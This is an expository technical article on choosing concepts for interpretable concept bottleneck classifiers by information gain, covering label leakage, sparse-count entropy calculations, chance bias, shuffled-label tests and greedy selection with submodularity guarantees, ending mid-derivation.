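# Selecting concepts for an interpretable classifier by information gain, and the risk of label leakage

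## Concept bottlenecks, information gain and the meanings of leakage

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a classifier that works in two steps. It first scores an input, such as a photograph or an email, on a list of concepts, which are properties a person can name and check, like "curved beak" or "mentions a refund". It then predicts the class from those scores alone. An ordinary neural network goes straight from pixels or words to a class, and a person can interpret little of what it computes in between. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) named the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. Their method is simple. They resize one layer of an existing network to have one unit per concept, then train those units to match human-annotated concept values.

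Builders of concept bottleneck models now often start from thousands of candidate concepts and must choose which to keep. One method, top-M selection, keeps the M candidates that share the most information with the class labels. It takes little compute and finds concepts that predict the class, but it can also select a concept that is just the label under another name, because no concept shares more information with the label.

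### Two steps and two promises

A filter for fraudulent emails might use two concepts, "time pressure" and "asks the reader to open an attachment". It receives a message x that warns that the recipient's account closes tonight and asks them to open an attached form. A function g first turns the message into concept scores ĉ = g(x), say 0.9 for time pressure and 0.2 for the attachment request. A second function f then turns the scores into a class, ŷ = f(ĉ). Here f multiplies the scores by weights of 2 and 3, adds the results, and outputs "fraudulent" if the total exceeds 3. The total is 1.8 + 0.6 = 2.4, so the filter lets the message through.

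A person who looks at the scores can see that this happened because the model missed the request to open the attachment. When she sets that score to 1, the total becomes 4.8 and the prediction changes to "fraudulent". A CBM is meant to let a person see why it predicted a class and update the prediction by correcting a concept score.

Koh and colleagues measured how correcting predicted concepts affected a model that graded osteoarthritis from knee x-rays. The model predicted ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to assign a grade on a four-level scale. Replacing two of the ten predicted values with radiologists' readings cut the typical error from over 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. However, the corrections came from stored annotations, not from people using the model at work.

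Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested the promised benefits of CBMs with 705 people. In their email study, participants classified 76% of messages correctly when working alone, 81% when shown the model's predicted label, and 83% when also shown the concepts. The difference between the last two is too small to count as a real gain. On messages the model got wrong, however, people who saw the concepts were right 68% of the time, against 55% for people who saw only the label. Across this study and a second one on sparrows, the researchers found that CBMs helped when the task felt difficult, when people interacted with the model, and when the concepts were easy to identify. Selecting concepts by class labels does not take into account how easy they are to identify.

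### Where candidate concepts come from

The oldest source of concepts is human annotation. Koh and colleagues used a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, in which crowdworkers had marked each photograph for 312 attributes such as wing colour. A single non-expert made each mark, and the marks were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species and gave every bird of that species the same values. This is called class-level annotation. They then dropped attributes found in fewer than ten species, which left 112.

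Annotation on this scale is expensive, so many builders ask a language model for concepts instead. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) describes how the builder supplies the class names and asks for attributes that describe them. The list costs almost nothing, but it comes directly from the labels.

Concepts can also come from text that people have already written or will write for a small fee. In *Automatic Concept Extraction for Concept Bottleneck-based Video Classification*, Jeyakumar, Cheng and colleagues (2022) collected short explanations of why a baseball clip carried its label, used a parser to cut them into phrases such as "the batter hit the ball", and grouped phrases that meant the same thing. Here too, the writers knew the label before they wrote. Jeyakumar and colleagues then used the labels to select from the pool, adding at each round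 the phrase that most increased the whole set's information about the labels.

The largest pools of candidate concepts come from sparse autoencoders, networks that represent another model's internal activity as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active for any one input. These features have no names. According to *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026), there can be more than 100,000 of them, so researchers usually name each one by showing a language model the inputs that activate it and asking what those inputs have in common.

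Nobody can read a bottleneck of that size, and most of it turns out to be unnecessary. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) sorted news articles by topic with a simple classifier over all 31,477 active features and got 90.4% right. A selected set of about 94 features did equally well. Their method picks features that explain the output of a second, opaque classifier, so it is related to label-based selection but not an example of it. A set of concepts can also be too small. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) note that more concepts can cover more of what the task needs but also make the model harder to interpret.

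Concept bottleneck methods differ in how they choose which concepts to keep. *Concepts from Representations* (2026) uses a language model, with instructions to give lower scores to shortcuts such as descriptions of the background. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) ranks each concept by the information it shares with the label, minus the information it shares with concepts already chosen.

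### Entropy and information gain

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the input. For a label Y whose classes y have probabilities p(y), it is

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y).

Entropy is measured in bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0.

Conditional entropy is the average uncertainty about the label that remains once a concept's value is known. For a concept C with values c,

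H(Y|C) = Σ p(c) H(Y|C = c).

Information gain is the difference H(Y) − H(Y|C). The term is familiar from decision trees. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it there as the entropy of a group of examples before a split minus the weighted entropy of the two groups after it. Information theorists call the same quantity mutual information and write it I(C;Y).

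Suppose there are eight emails, four fraudulent and four legitimate. The labels are evenly split, so H(Y) = 1 bit. Four of the emails put the reader under time pressure, and three of those are fraudulent. The entropy within that group is −¾ log₂ ¾ − ¼ log₂ ¼, or about 0.81 bits. The other four emails include one fraudulent and three legitimate, so their entropy is also about 0.81 bits. The information gain of "time pressure" is therefore 1 bit minus the average of 0.81, or about 0.19 bits. Real pools contain rare concepts recorded as counts instead of yes or no, which complicates the arithmetic but does not change the definition.

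The gain is always between zero and H(Y). It is zero when the concept is equally common in every class, and H(Y) when the concept's value determines the label. A candidate called "phishing attempt", true of the four fraudulent emails and no others, has a gain of 1 bit, the maximum. The concept "contains the footer added by the archive" has the same gain if all the fraudulent emails, and no others, came from that archive. The gain depends only on the probabilities, not on what the concept's name means or whether the concept describes evidence of fraud.

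### Four things called leakage

Researchers use the word "leakage" for several different faults, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing about the others.

A label-proxy concept predicts a class by restating it or marking an artefact tied to it, rather than by describing evidence for it. For example, *Coreset Selection via LLM-based Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) includes each class's own name in its concept list, along with attributes unique to that class. The class name does no harm there because the aim is to choose training data, but it would explain nothing if a classifier used it to justify a prediction, as in saying that an email is phishing because it is a phishing attempt.

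This is the main worry about label-based selection, because it ranks concepts by how much they reveal about the label, and such concepts reveal it directly. How strongly the ranking favors them depends on the task. With two classes, a concept that restates the label gets the top score. With 200 equally common classes, a yes-or-no concept true of exactly one class has an information gain of only about 0.045 bits, while an attribute shared by every member of half the classes, and by no others, has a gain of one bit.

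Concept-score leakage is label information in a concept score beyond what the concept's true value contains. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) writes it as I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y), where Ĉ is the score and C the true value; later tests estimate the size of that excess. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with a classifier of celebrity photographs whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps it predict "male". Training adds this extra information to the score, and it is not part of the concept itself. It can still affect selection, because a builder who computes information gain from scores instead of true values will include the leaked information in the concept's gain.

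Selection leakage occurs when a model's choice of concepts for a given input carries information about the label. Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, recall a digit classifier in which one component kept a single pixel of each image and hid the rest, with no loss of accuracy. The component had in effect recognised the digit and encoded it in its choice of pixel. They prove that a selector avoids this leakage, and a related problem concerning hidden features, only if the probability of making a given selection depends solely on the values that selection reveals. Plain top-M selection meets this condition because it uses the same list for every input.

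Evaluation leakage means using the labels of test examples to choose concepts. If coin tosses determined the values of 31,477 candidate concepts on the eight emails, about 246 candidates would separate the fraudulent emails from the legitimate ones perfectly by luck. They would score perfectly when tested on the same eight emails but would predict the label of a ninth no better than chance. Koh and colleagues avoided a similar problem when ranking concepts for correction on the x-rays by computing the ranking on a separate validation set and reporting results on test patients. For the birds, they had already used the validation photographs for training, so they corrected concepts in random order.

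### When choosing by the label does harm

A classifier cannot predict a class from concepts that carry no information about it. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a concept list without "scales": a model confined to that list will struggle to recognise reptiles, even if each score faithfully reflects its concept. A list is complete when the rest of the input adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known, or I(Y;X|C) ≈ 0. Few real lists come close, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some concept-score leakage is useful in such cases because it makes up for the missing concepts. Looking at the labels is a reasonable way to find the concepts a task needs.

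A high information gain is not suspicious in itself. Radiologists use the ten knee concepts directly when they assign the arthritis grade, so the concepts naturally predict it well, but a radiologist can see a bone spur on an x-ray before deciding on a grade. Stammer and colleagues take a similar view of broad concepts that correlate strongly with the label: if the classes really differ in a coarse way, a coarse concept is a sufficient explanation. They also concede that their selection method copies the opaque classifier that guides it, including any shortcuts it has learned.

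A rough test of whether a concept is useful in the bottleneck is whether a person can check it without first deciding the class. A user can correct a wrong score for "asks the reader to open an attachment" just by reading the email, but to correct one for "phishing attempt" she must first work out whether the email is a phishing attempt, which is the whole task. Some concepts will be borderline, such as "impersonates a bank", which nearly settles the class but which someone could still check against the sender's address.

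Artefacts can pass this test and still do harm. Koh and colleagues built a version of the bird dataset in which each species appeared against its own kind of background during training, then reshuffled the backgrounds for the test. Anyone can see a background such as a forest path in a photograph, but a "forest path" concept would have identified the species exactly in training and pointed to the wrong one in the test. An ordinary classifier misidentified 63% of the reshuffled birds, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models, whose concepts described the birds and not the backgrounds. That advantage depended on someone having written the concept list to describe birds. Ranking concepts by information gain on those training labels would have given no reason to exclude the backgrounds.

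High accuracy does not show that a CBM's concepts are meaningful either. Tapli and colleagues replaced the concepts in a common type of CBM with random letter strings, and it still classified more than 85% of images correctly on a 100-class task. Both of its steps were linear, and two consecutive linear steps are equivalent to one, so the model could classify images directly from their features, whatever the concepts were called.

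A fair test of label-based selection therefore has to compare it with another selection method, using the same pool and the same M. The test has to measure whether ranking by the label leaves a person with more concepts that restate the class or mark an artefact, and how much accuracy the other method would lose.

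## Calculating information gain for sparse concept counts

Ranking candidate concepts by information gain starts with a table that has one row for each input and one column for each concept. Each cell holds a count, such as the number of sentences in an email that put the reader under time pressure, or the number of words on which a sparse autoencoder feature is active. Most cells are zero, because any one email mentions only a few of the thousands of things it could. The zeros mean the calculation takes less computation, but they also carry information about the label, so leaving them out of the score can put concepts in the wrong order.

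### From counts to conditional entropy

Take one concept and N inputs. Let n_v be the number of inputs in which the concept's count is v, and let n_vy be the number of those inputs that belong to class y. The share of inputs with count v is then n_v/N, and the share of those inputs in class y is n_vy/n_v. Putting these shares into the definition of conditional entropy gives

H(Y|C) = −Σ_v (n_v/N) Σ_y (n_vy/n_v) log₂(n_vy/n_v).

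The two n_v outside the logarithm cancel. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, and the values of n_vy for a given v add up to n_v, so the expression becomes

H(Y|C) = (1/N) Σ_v [n_v log₂ n_v − Σ_y n_vy log₂ n_vy],

where 0 log₂ 0 counts as 0. Everything in the formula comes from one small table per concept, with a row for each count value and a column for each class. H(Y) is the same for every concept, so the concept with the highest information gain is the one with the lowest conditional entropy.

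### Counting only the nonzero cells

Filling in the small tables by visiting every cell of the big one takes time proportional to the number of inputs times the number of concepts. Chickering and Heckerman (2013), in *Fast Learning From Sparse Data*, describe a faster method for data in which most variables usually have the same default value, which here is zero. Programs normally store such data as a list for each input, containing only the concepts that occur in it and their counts. For concept counts, the method works like this:

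1. Count the inputs in each class. Call these totals N_y.
2. Go through the inputs one at a time. For each concept listed with count v in an input of class y, add one to that concept's n_vy.
3. Fill in each concept's zero row by subtraction. The entry n_0y is N_y minus the concept's other entries for class y.
4. Apply the formula for H(Y|C).

The pass through the data takes time proportional to the number of nonzero cells, plus a small amount for each input. The subtraction then takes one step for each pair of concept and class. With 31,477 concepts and 200 classes, that is about 6.3 million steps, which a computer can do quickly. The method handles counts with many values as easily as yes-or-no concepts, because only the zero row comes from subtraction.

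The time saved can be large. Chickering and Heckerman used data from the MSNBC news site showing which of 2,922 stories each of about a million visitors read on one day in 1998. In the full table of visitors by stories, only one in 247 of the roughly 3 billion cells is nonzero. A clustering program that combined this way of counting with a related shortcut finished in under nine minutes, while the ordinary version took nearly eight hours.

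### Three concepts in 1,000 emails

Consider 1,000 emails, 500 fraudulent and 500 legitimate, so that H(Y) is 1 bit. To keep the arithmetic short, treat each count as either zero or nonzero. The concept "asks for gift-card codes" occurs in 38 fraudulent emails and 2 legitimate ones. By subtraction, 462 fraudulent and 498 legitimate emails lack it. The nonzero row contributes

40 log₂ 40 − 38 log₂ 38 − 2 log₂ 2 ≈ 11.5

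to the sum in the formula, and the zero row contributes

960 log₂ 960 − 462 log₂ 462 − 498 log₂ 498 ≈ 959.0.

Adding these and dividing by 1,000 gives a conditional entropy of 0.970 bits, so the information gain is 0.030 bits.

The table below gives the results for this concept and two others. "Time pressure" is common in both classes. "Phishing attempt" is the name of the fraudulent class, and the model that scores it is sometimes wrong. The table also splits each gain between the emails that have the concept and those that lack it. Each part is the drop from 1 bit to the group's entropy, multiplied by the group's share of the 1,000 emails.

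| Concept | Fraudulent emails with it | Legitimate emails with it | Gain from emails with it (bits) | Gain from emails without it (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for gift-card codes | 38 | 2 | 0.029 | 0.001 | 0.030 |
| Time pressure | 260 | 140 | 0.026 | 0.017 | 0.044 |
| Phishing attempt | 450 | 10 | 0.390 | 0.300 | 0.690 |

Gift-card codes would rank well above time pressure if only the emails containing each concept were considered, because 95% of the emails that ask for the codes are fraudulent, compared with 65% of the emails that apply time pressure. Gift-card codes would still rank slightly higher after weighting by the number of emails with each concept. Including the emails without each concept puts time pressure first. The chance of fraud falls from 50% to 40% for the 600 emails without time pressure, but only to 48% for emails that don't ask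 for gift-card codes, because nearly all fraudulent emails also lack such a request.

Some tools do score concepts only where they occur. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a program for browsing a text classifier's features. One of its rankings orders features by the percentage of their activating texts that belong to a chosen class. A feature active in a single fraudulent email would score 100% and rank above even the class name. This does little harm in a browsing tool, especially as SAEfarer also shows how often each feature is active, but it would be a serious fault in a bottleneck. Ten concepts as rare as gift-card codes could cover at most 400 of the 1,000 emails, and the classifier would receive only zeros for the rest.

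The zero row also makes rankings slow to update. Each new email changes a class total, and with it the zero row of every concept the email lacks, so an exact ranking requires rescoring the whole pool. *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams* (Tatti, 2026) gives a shortcut for yes-or-no features and two classes. It groups features by how often each class occurs among the inputs that lack them, and most of its updates involve only the features present in the new input. It finds a feature whose conditional entropy is within a chosen percentage of the lowest. For rare concepts, that percentage has to be very small. For example, the conditional entropies of gift-card codes and time pressure, 0.970 and 0.956 bits, differ by only 1.5%, although time pressure has about one and a half times the gain.

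### Presence, bins or raw counts

Treating a count as zero or nonzero discards how often the concept occurs. The cost of doing this has an exact size. Let B record whether the concept occurs at all. Then

I(C;Y) = I(B;Y) + p(B = 1) × I(C;Y | B = 1).

The last term is the information that the count adds among inputs where the concept occurs. It cannot exceed those inputs' share of the data multiplied by the label uncertainty that remains among them. For gift-card codes the limit is 0.04 × 0.286, or about 0.011 bits. For time pressure it is about 0.37 bits, so counting could add much more information.

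Suppose that 200 of the 400 emails with time pressure apply it once, and 100 of those are fraudulent. The other 200 apply it more than once, and 160 of those are fraudulent. Presence alone still has a gain of 0.044 bits, but a table with separate rows for none, one and several has a gain of 0.073 bits.

Recording only whether a concept occurs, and not how often, usually loses less information when texts are short. Forman (2003), in *An Extensive Empirical Study of Feature Selection Metrics for Text Classification*, used only the presence or absence of words, reasoning that words seldom repeat in short documents, so their counts add little.

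Long documents are different. Martini, Cardillo and De Los Rios (2017), in *Entropic selection of concepts unveils hidden topics in documents corpora*, studied 15,040 concepts in about 190,000 physics papers. For each concept c they calculated the entropy of its count among the papers that contain it,

S_c = −Σ_t q_c(t) ln q_c(t),

where t runs from 1 upwards and q_c(t) is the share of those papers in which the concept occurs t times. This measures how varied the counts are. It involves no class labels, and Martini and colleagues used it to find generic concepts, such as "Hamiltonian", that do little to separate one topic from another. They also found that the counts typically have a long tail, with many large values that each occur in only a few papers. In an information gain calculation on raw counts, every one of those values would get its own row.

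Grouping counts into bins avoids this problem while keeping some of the extra information. A builder might use four rows, for counts of 0, 1, 2 to 3, and 4 or more. It is safest to fix the boundaries without looking at the labels, because otherwise the builder may pick boundaries that happen to give the highest gain on this sample.

Document length can also distort counts. If fraudulent emails tend to be longer, almost every concept will occur more often in them, and each concept's information gain will partly measure length. Forman suggests normalising counts when lengths vary widely, and Martini and colleagues suggest dividing each count by document length.

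### How chance inflates the gain

Decision-tree researchers noticed in the 1980s that information gain favours features with many values. Ross Quinlan, who developed the tree-building algorithm ID3, explained that splitting one value of a feature into two can only raise the feature's measured gain or leave it unchanged, even when the distinction is irrelevant to the task.

Unrounded sparse autoencoder activations are an extreme case. If every input has a slightly different activation, each row of the concept's table contains exactly one input. The conditional entropy is then zero, so the measured gain is H(Y), the maximum, even if the activations are pure noise.

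The estimate also runs high with only a few values. In any finite sample, the classes will be split a little differently from row to row by accident. Gain is never negative, so for an irrelevant concept these accidents can only push it above its true value of zero. If the concept has |C| possible values and there are |Y| classes, the average measured gain is roughly

(|C| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

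When a concept is unrelated to the label, its measured gain multiplied by 2N ln 2 approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean of (|C| − 1)(|Y| − 1), which is a standard statistical result.

For a yes-or-no concept in the 1,000 emails, the bias is about 0.0007 bits. With 10,000 photographs of 200 bird species, it is about 0.014 bits for a yes-or-no concept and 0.14 bits for a concept with eleven count values. A yes-or-no concept that identifies one of the 200 species perfectly has a gain of only 0.045 bits, so an uninformative eleven-value concept could rank above it if both kinds are ranked together.

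Quinlan's remedy was the gain ratio, which divides a feature's gain by the entropy of its own values, H(C). A feature with many values usually has high entropy, which lowers its score. But a rare concept has very low entropy, which raises its score. Gift-card codes have a gain ratio of 0.12 and time pressure 0.045, which reverses their ranking by information gain. A concept that occurs in only one of the 1,000 emails has a gain ratio of 0.088, nearly double that of time pressure. Quinlan guarded against this by applying the ratio only to features with at least average gain. This offers little protection in a sparse pool, where most concepts are rare and the average gain is low.

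Another possible remedy is to subtract the estimated bias from each concept's gain. This works for common concepts but not for rare ones, because the bias formula assumes that chance alone would put at least a few inputs in every cell of the concept's table. Forman notes the same weakness in the chi-squared test, which behaves erratically when the expected counts are very small.

Suppose there are 50 photographs of each of the 200 species, and a concept occurs in ten photographs, all of the same species. The probability of this happening by chance is less than one in 10²⁰. But the concept's gain is only 0.008 bits, because it occurs in so few of the 10,000 photographs. Subtracting 0.014 bits would make its score negative.

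### Shuffled labels and frequency cut-offs

A more reliable approach is to measure the effect of chance directly. The builder leaves the concept counts as they are, reassigns the labels to the inputs at random, and recalculates the gain, repeating this perhaps 1,000 times. The average gain over the shuffles estimates the bias, and the share of shuffles with a gain at least as large as the real one estimates how often chance alone would produce such a gain. Shuffling changes neither the number of inputs with each count value nor the size of each class, so the test remains valid for rare concepts. If the builder used the labels to choose bin boundaries, she has to choose them again for each shuffle.

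When the pool is large, a concept can have a gain well above the shuffled average by chance. If 31,477 yes-or-no concepts were unrelated to fraud and to each other, and each was reasonably common in the 1,000 emails, their gains would average 0.0007 bits, but the highest would typically reach about 0.013. The builder can allow for this by recording the highest gain in the whole pool for each shuffle and comparing the real gains with those. Gift-card codes, with a gain of 0.030 bits, would still pass.

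"Phishing attempt" would also pass the shuffling test, as would a footer that an archive had added to every fraudulent email, because both are related to the label in this data. Shuffling can rule out associations that arise by chance in sampling, but it cannot distinguish evidence for a class from a restatement of the class.

A minimum-frequency cut-off is a cruder remedy that takes almost no effort. In Forman's example, a collection of 1,800 computer science abstracts contained about 12,500 different words, and dropping those that occurred fewer than three times removed 7,333. Such words are unlikely to appear often enough in new documents to be useful. They are also hard to tell apart. For example, 1,536 words occurred in exactly two abstracts, both outside the target class, so they all had the same information gain.

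Builders often apply a cut-off to the whole dataset before setting aside test examples. Forman acknowledges that this reveals something about the test set but considers it acceptable because it does not use the test labels. Choosing concepts by information gain on the whole dataset would use those labels, so it would be evaluation leakage.

A cut-off affects the top of the ranking less than one might expect from these numbers. With two equally common classes, a concept that occurs in three of 1,000 emails has a gain of at most about 0.003 bits, so top-M selection would normally discard it anyway. With many classes, too high a cut-off can remove useful concepts. For example, a concept that perfectly identifies one bird species occurs in only 50 of the 10,000 photographs, so a minimum of 100 would exclude it.

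### Early comparisons on words

Researchers in text classification faced the same selection problem decades before concept bottlenecks, with words in place of concepts. *A Comparative Study on Feature Selection in Text Categorization* (Yang and Pedersen, 1997) compared five ways of choosing words and found that information gain and chi-squared worked best. Using information gain to remove up to 98% of the distinct words from a collection of Reuters news stories made a nearest-neighbour classifier more accurate.

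However, keeping the words that occurred in the most documents worked about as well, and word frequency correlated strongly with information gain. Information gain may therefore have worked partly because it tends to pick common words.

Yang and Pedersen also tested a score they confusingly called "mutual information", which differs from information gain and performed very badly. It compares how often a word and a class occur together with how often they would by chance, and it ignores documents that lack the word. By that measure, gift-card codes would score higher than time pressure.

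Forman's larger study compared twelve scores on 229 two-class problems, using a support vector machine, which was then among the best classifiers for text. Information gain worked best when only 20 to 50 words were allowed, about as many concepts as a person might be willing to read. With 500 to 1,000 words, a new score called bi-normal separation did clearly better. It converts the rate at which a word occurs in each class to a position on the bell curve and takes the distance between the two positions.

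Bi-normal separation gives gift-card codes a score of about 1.2 and time pressure about 0.6. This suggests a reason for the difference between short and long lists. Each word in a short list has to be useful for many documents, while a long list has room for words that are rare but highly specific. Information gain did less well when one class was much larger than the other, and bi-normal separation did better at every list length on problems where the imbalance exceeded 67 to 1.

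These studies measured only how well the selected words predicted the class. In one of Forman's examples, the task was to identify papers on probabilistic methods, and "probabilistic" was one of the predictive words. The word is useful for filtering documents, but in a concept bottleneck it would be a label-proxy concept.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder for text produces activations for each token, which is a word or part of a word. To calculate information gain, the builder has to combine each feature's activations into one value per text, then decide which values count as the concept being present. Stammer and colleagues' AnyBottle, for example, takes each feature's highest activation across the tokens. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds up each feature's activations and records a 1 if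 the total exceeds 1, and a 0 otherwise. With this method, a feature that is weakly active throughout a text can pass the threshold in a long text but not in a short one.

Gallifant and colleagues tested these yes-or-no features on tasks such as detecting toxic comments and attempts to get around a language model's safeguards. A simple classifier that used all of the features generally did better than classifiers based on word frequencies or on the model's internal activations. Keeping the strongest activations for each token, without converting them to yes or no, sometimes did slightly better, so presence or absence preserved most of the useful information on these tasks.

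They got mixed results when they compared the full set of features with short lists of those whose average activation differed most between the two classes. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) ranks features the same way. On toxic comments in several languages, with training sets of different sizes, the full set had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, and the short lists had scores of 0.75 to 0.80. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision with the share of toxic comments found. In another comparison, which included training on one language and testing on another, the short lists did better on average and varied less.

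Ranking features by difference in averages is close to ranking them by information gain when the features are yes-or-no. The difference is then the gap between the rates at which a concept occurs in each class, which is 0.07 for gift-card codes and 0.24 for time pressure. With raw activations, the two rankings can differ substantially, since a feature with large activations can show a large difference only because of its scale.

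Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, built autoencoders whose features are binary from the start, to stop features from carrying uninterpretable information in the strength of their activation. The binary features got higher interpretability scores, but they reconstructed the original model's activity less accurately, and more of them were active extremely often and had no clear meaning. When Quirke and colleagues adjusted the scores for how often features were active, ordinary features scored slightly higher.

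*Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025), which uses a different training method, reports no significant loss of reconstruction accuracy compared with ordinary autoencoders. It also finds fewer features that are active almost all the time. This matters for selection because a feature present in nearly every text has almost no information gain as a yes-or-no concept, even if its strength varies with the class.

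Published concept pipelines that use information gain generally calculate it from binary values, and none appears to calculate it from raw counts. *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* calculates the standard mutual information between binary concepts and class labels, then adjusts for redundancy.

In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) choose features by the mutual information between the class label and whether the feature fires. They do not give a formula, but for a yes-or-no feature the calculation needs only a table with two rows, like those for the emails. To avoid evaluation leakage when tuning the classifier, they repeat the selection within each training split.

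Delisle and Tan tried this on eight language models and four tasks, which involved classifying texts by sentiment, topic or emotion. With 20 selected features, accuracy averaged between 74% and 81%, depending on the model, compared with 46% to 49% for 20 random features. Classifiers that used the model's full internal activity reached 79% to 86%. These results show that the score finds predictive features, but random selection is a weak baseline, and the test did not cover what the selected features meant.

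When Delisle and Tan retrained autoencoders from different random starting points, only 44% to 68% of the candidate features had a close match in another run. Retraining the autoencoder may therefore produce a different list of concepts, even if the data and scoring formula stay the same.

The benefit of adding features also fell quickly. The highest-ranked feature alone gave an average accuracy of 56% to 63% with ordinary autoencoders. Going from one feature to 20 added 16 to 22 percentage points, but going from 20 to 100 added only three or four.

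## From scores to a set of M concepts

Information gain scores one concept at a time, but a bottleneck uses M concepts together, and the M highest scorers are not always the best M to combine. Trying every combination is infeasible, since a pool of 31,477 candidates contains more than 10⁷¹ sets of 20. *Information-theoretic Feature Selection via Tensor Decomposition and Submodularity* (2020) notes that finding the set with the most joint information about the label is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Builders therefore use shortcuts, each of which fails on some simple cases.

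### Ranking concepts one at a time

Top-M selection calculates every candidate's information gain and keeps the M candidates with the highest gains. This maximises the sum of individual gains. But *An Embarrassingly Simple Data Selection Strategy for Million-Scale Multi-Modal Instruction-Tuning* (2025) points out that, in the similar task of choosing training data, a score that adds up over items does not penalise redundancy.

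In the example of 1,000 emails, "phishing attempt" would come first on any of these lists, so we leave it out here. "Time pressure" has a gain of 0.044 bits, and "asks for gift-card codes" has a gain of 0.030 bits. If the pool also contains "urges the reader to act quickly", which marks exactly the same emails as "time pressure", those two concepts have the same gain and fill a top-2 list. Together they still give only 0.044 bits. "Time pressure" and "asks for gift-card codes" together give 0.072 bits if they occur independently of each other within each class.

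A single overall ranking can also leave some classes with no useful concepts. To prevent this, a builder can rank the candidates separately for each class, using a yes-or-no label for whether an example belongs to that class, and keep the top k from each ranking.

Ranking concepts separately for each class changes which ones come first. In an overall ranking for 200 equally common bird species, a concept true of exactly one species comes far below an attribute shared by half of them. In that species' own ranking, the single-species concept has a gain of 0.045 bits, the maximum possible, while the shared attribute has a gain of only 0.005 bits. Ranking per class therefore puts a concept that restates the class at the top, however many classes there are.

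### Greedy forward selection

Greedy forward selection scores each candidate by what it adds to the concepts already chosen:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. For each remaining candidate C, calculate I(Y; C | C_S), the information C adds about the label once the values of the concepts in S are known.
3. Move the candidate that adds the most into S.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S contains M concepts.

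The information added at each step sums to I(Y; C_S), the information the whole set provides about the label. Once "time pressure" is in the set, its duplicate adds nothing and gift-card codes add 0.028 bits, so the duplicate is no longer selected.

*Selective Concept Models* (Barker, Collins and colleagues, 2023) uses this method and its reverse, backward elimination, which starts with all the concepts and repeatedly drops the one whose removal loses the least information. The paper gives the example of belly colour and wing colour, which may each predict a bird's species but are so strongly correlated that a model may need only one. A single run in either direction produces a concept list of every length.

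The joint information is hard to estimate. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 possible combinations, so in a sample of 1,000 emails many combinations occur only once. Even if coin tosses determined all ten concepts, a table of those combinations would appear to give about 0.6 bits of information about the label.

Barker and colleagues avoid the table by training a neural network to predict the class from random subsets of the concepts. The network also takes as input which concepts are hidden, so it can distinguish a hidden concept from an absent one. They then use the entropy of its predictions in place of H(Y|C_S). They choose concepts separately for each input, so the choice can depend on the values of concepts that the user never sees, which could cause selection leakage. But they hide concepts at random during training, so the network cannot learn to infer the class from which concepts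 are chosen.

Greedy selection can also miss concepts that are useful only in combination. Suppose half of all emails are in German, half of all recipients have set their accounts to German, and the two are independent. An email is fraudulent exactly when its language does not match the account's, so the label is the exclusive-or of two fair bits. Half of the German emails and half of the others are fraudulent, so the email's language alone has zero gain. The same is true of the account setting. Together, the two concepts determine the label and have a gain of 1 bit.

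At the first step, greedy selection prefers any concept with a positive gain to either of these. The gain of one rises to a full bit only after greedy selection has picked the other by chance. Backward elimination would keep both, because dropping either loses a bit, but it has to start from a reliable estimate of the joint information in the entire pool.

A related example with four features, from *Duality between Feature Selection and Data Clustering* (2016), shows that the best short list may not be part of the best longer one. The best single feature gives 1 bit, and the best pair adds a minor feature worth a third of a bit. The best three give 2 bits by replacing the minor feature with the other two, which are useful only together. Greedy selection takes the minor feature second, so it still has only 1⅓ bits after three steps.

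### The greedy guarantee and its condition

A score is submodular, or has diminishing returns, if a concept adds no more to a larger set than to a smaller set inside it. If such a score also never falls when a concept is added, greedy selection finds a set of M concepts with at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest score that any M concepts can reach.

The proof starts from the best score that any M concepts can reach, OPT. At any step, adding all M concepts of the best set to the current set would bring the score to at least OPT. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains sum to at least their joint gain, so at least one of them must close at least 1/M of the remaining gap. The greedy choice closes at least as much. After M steps, the gap is at most (1 − 1/M)^M times OPT, which is 25% for two concepts, 35% for ten, and approaches 1/e, or 37%, as M grows. According to *Submodularity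 In Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a gap smaller than 1/e of OPT for submodular scores in general, unless P = NP.

Information about the label is not always submodular. In the German email example, the account setting adds no information to an empty set but one bit to a set that already contains the email's language. Krause and Guestrin (2012) show this with an exclusive-or in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*. They also prove that I(Y; C_S) is submodular if the concepts are independent of each other given the label, as the naive Bayes classifier assumes.

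*Learning and Optimization with Submodular Functions* (2015) derives this from another way of writing what a concept adds:

I(Y; C | C_S) = H(C | C_S) − H(C | C_S, Y).

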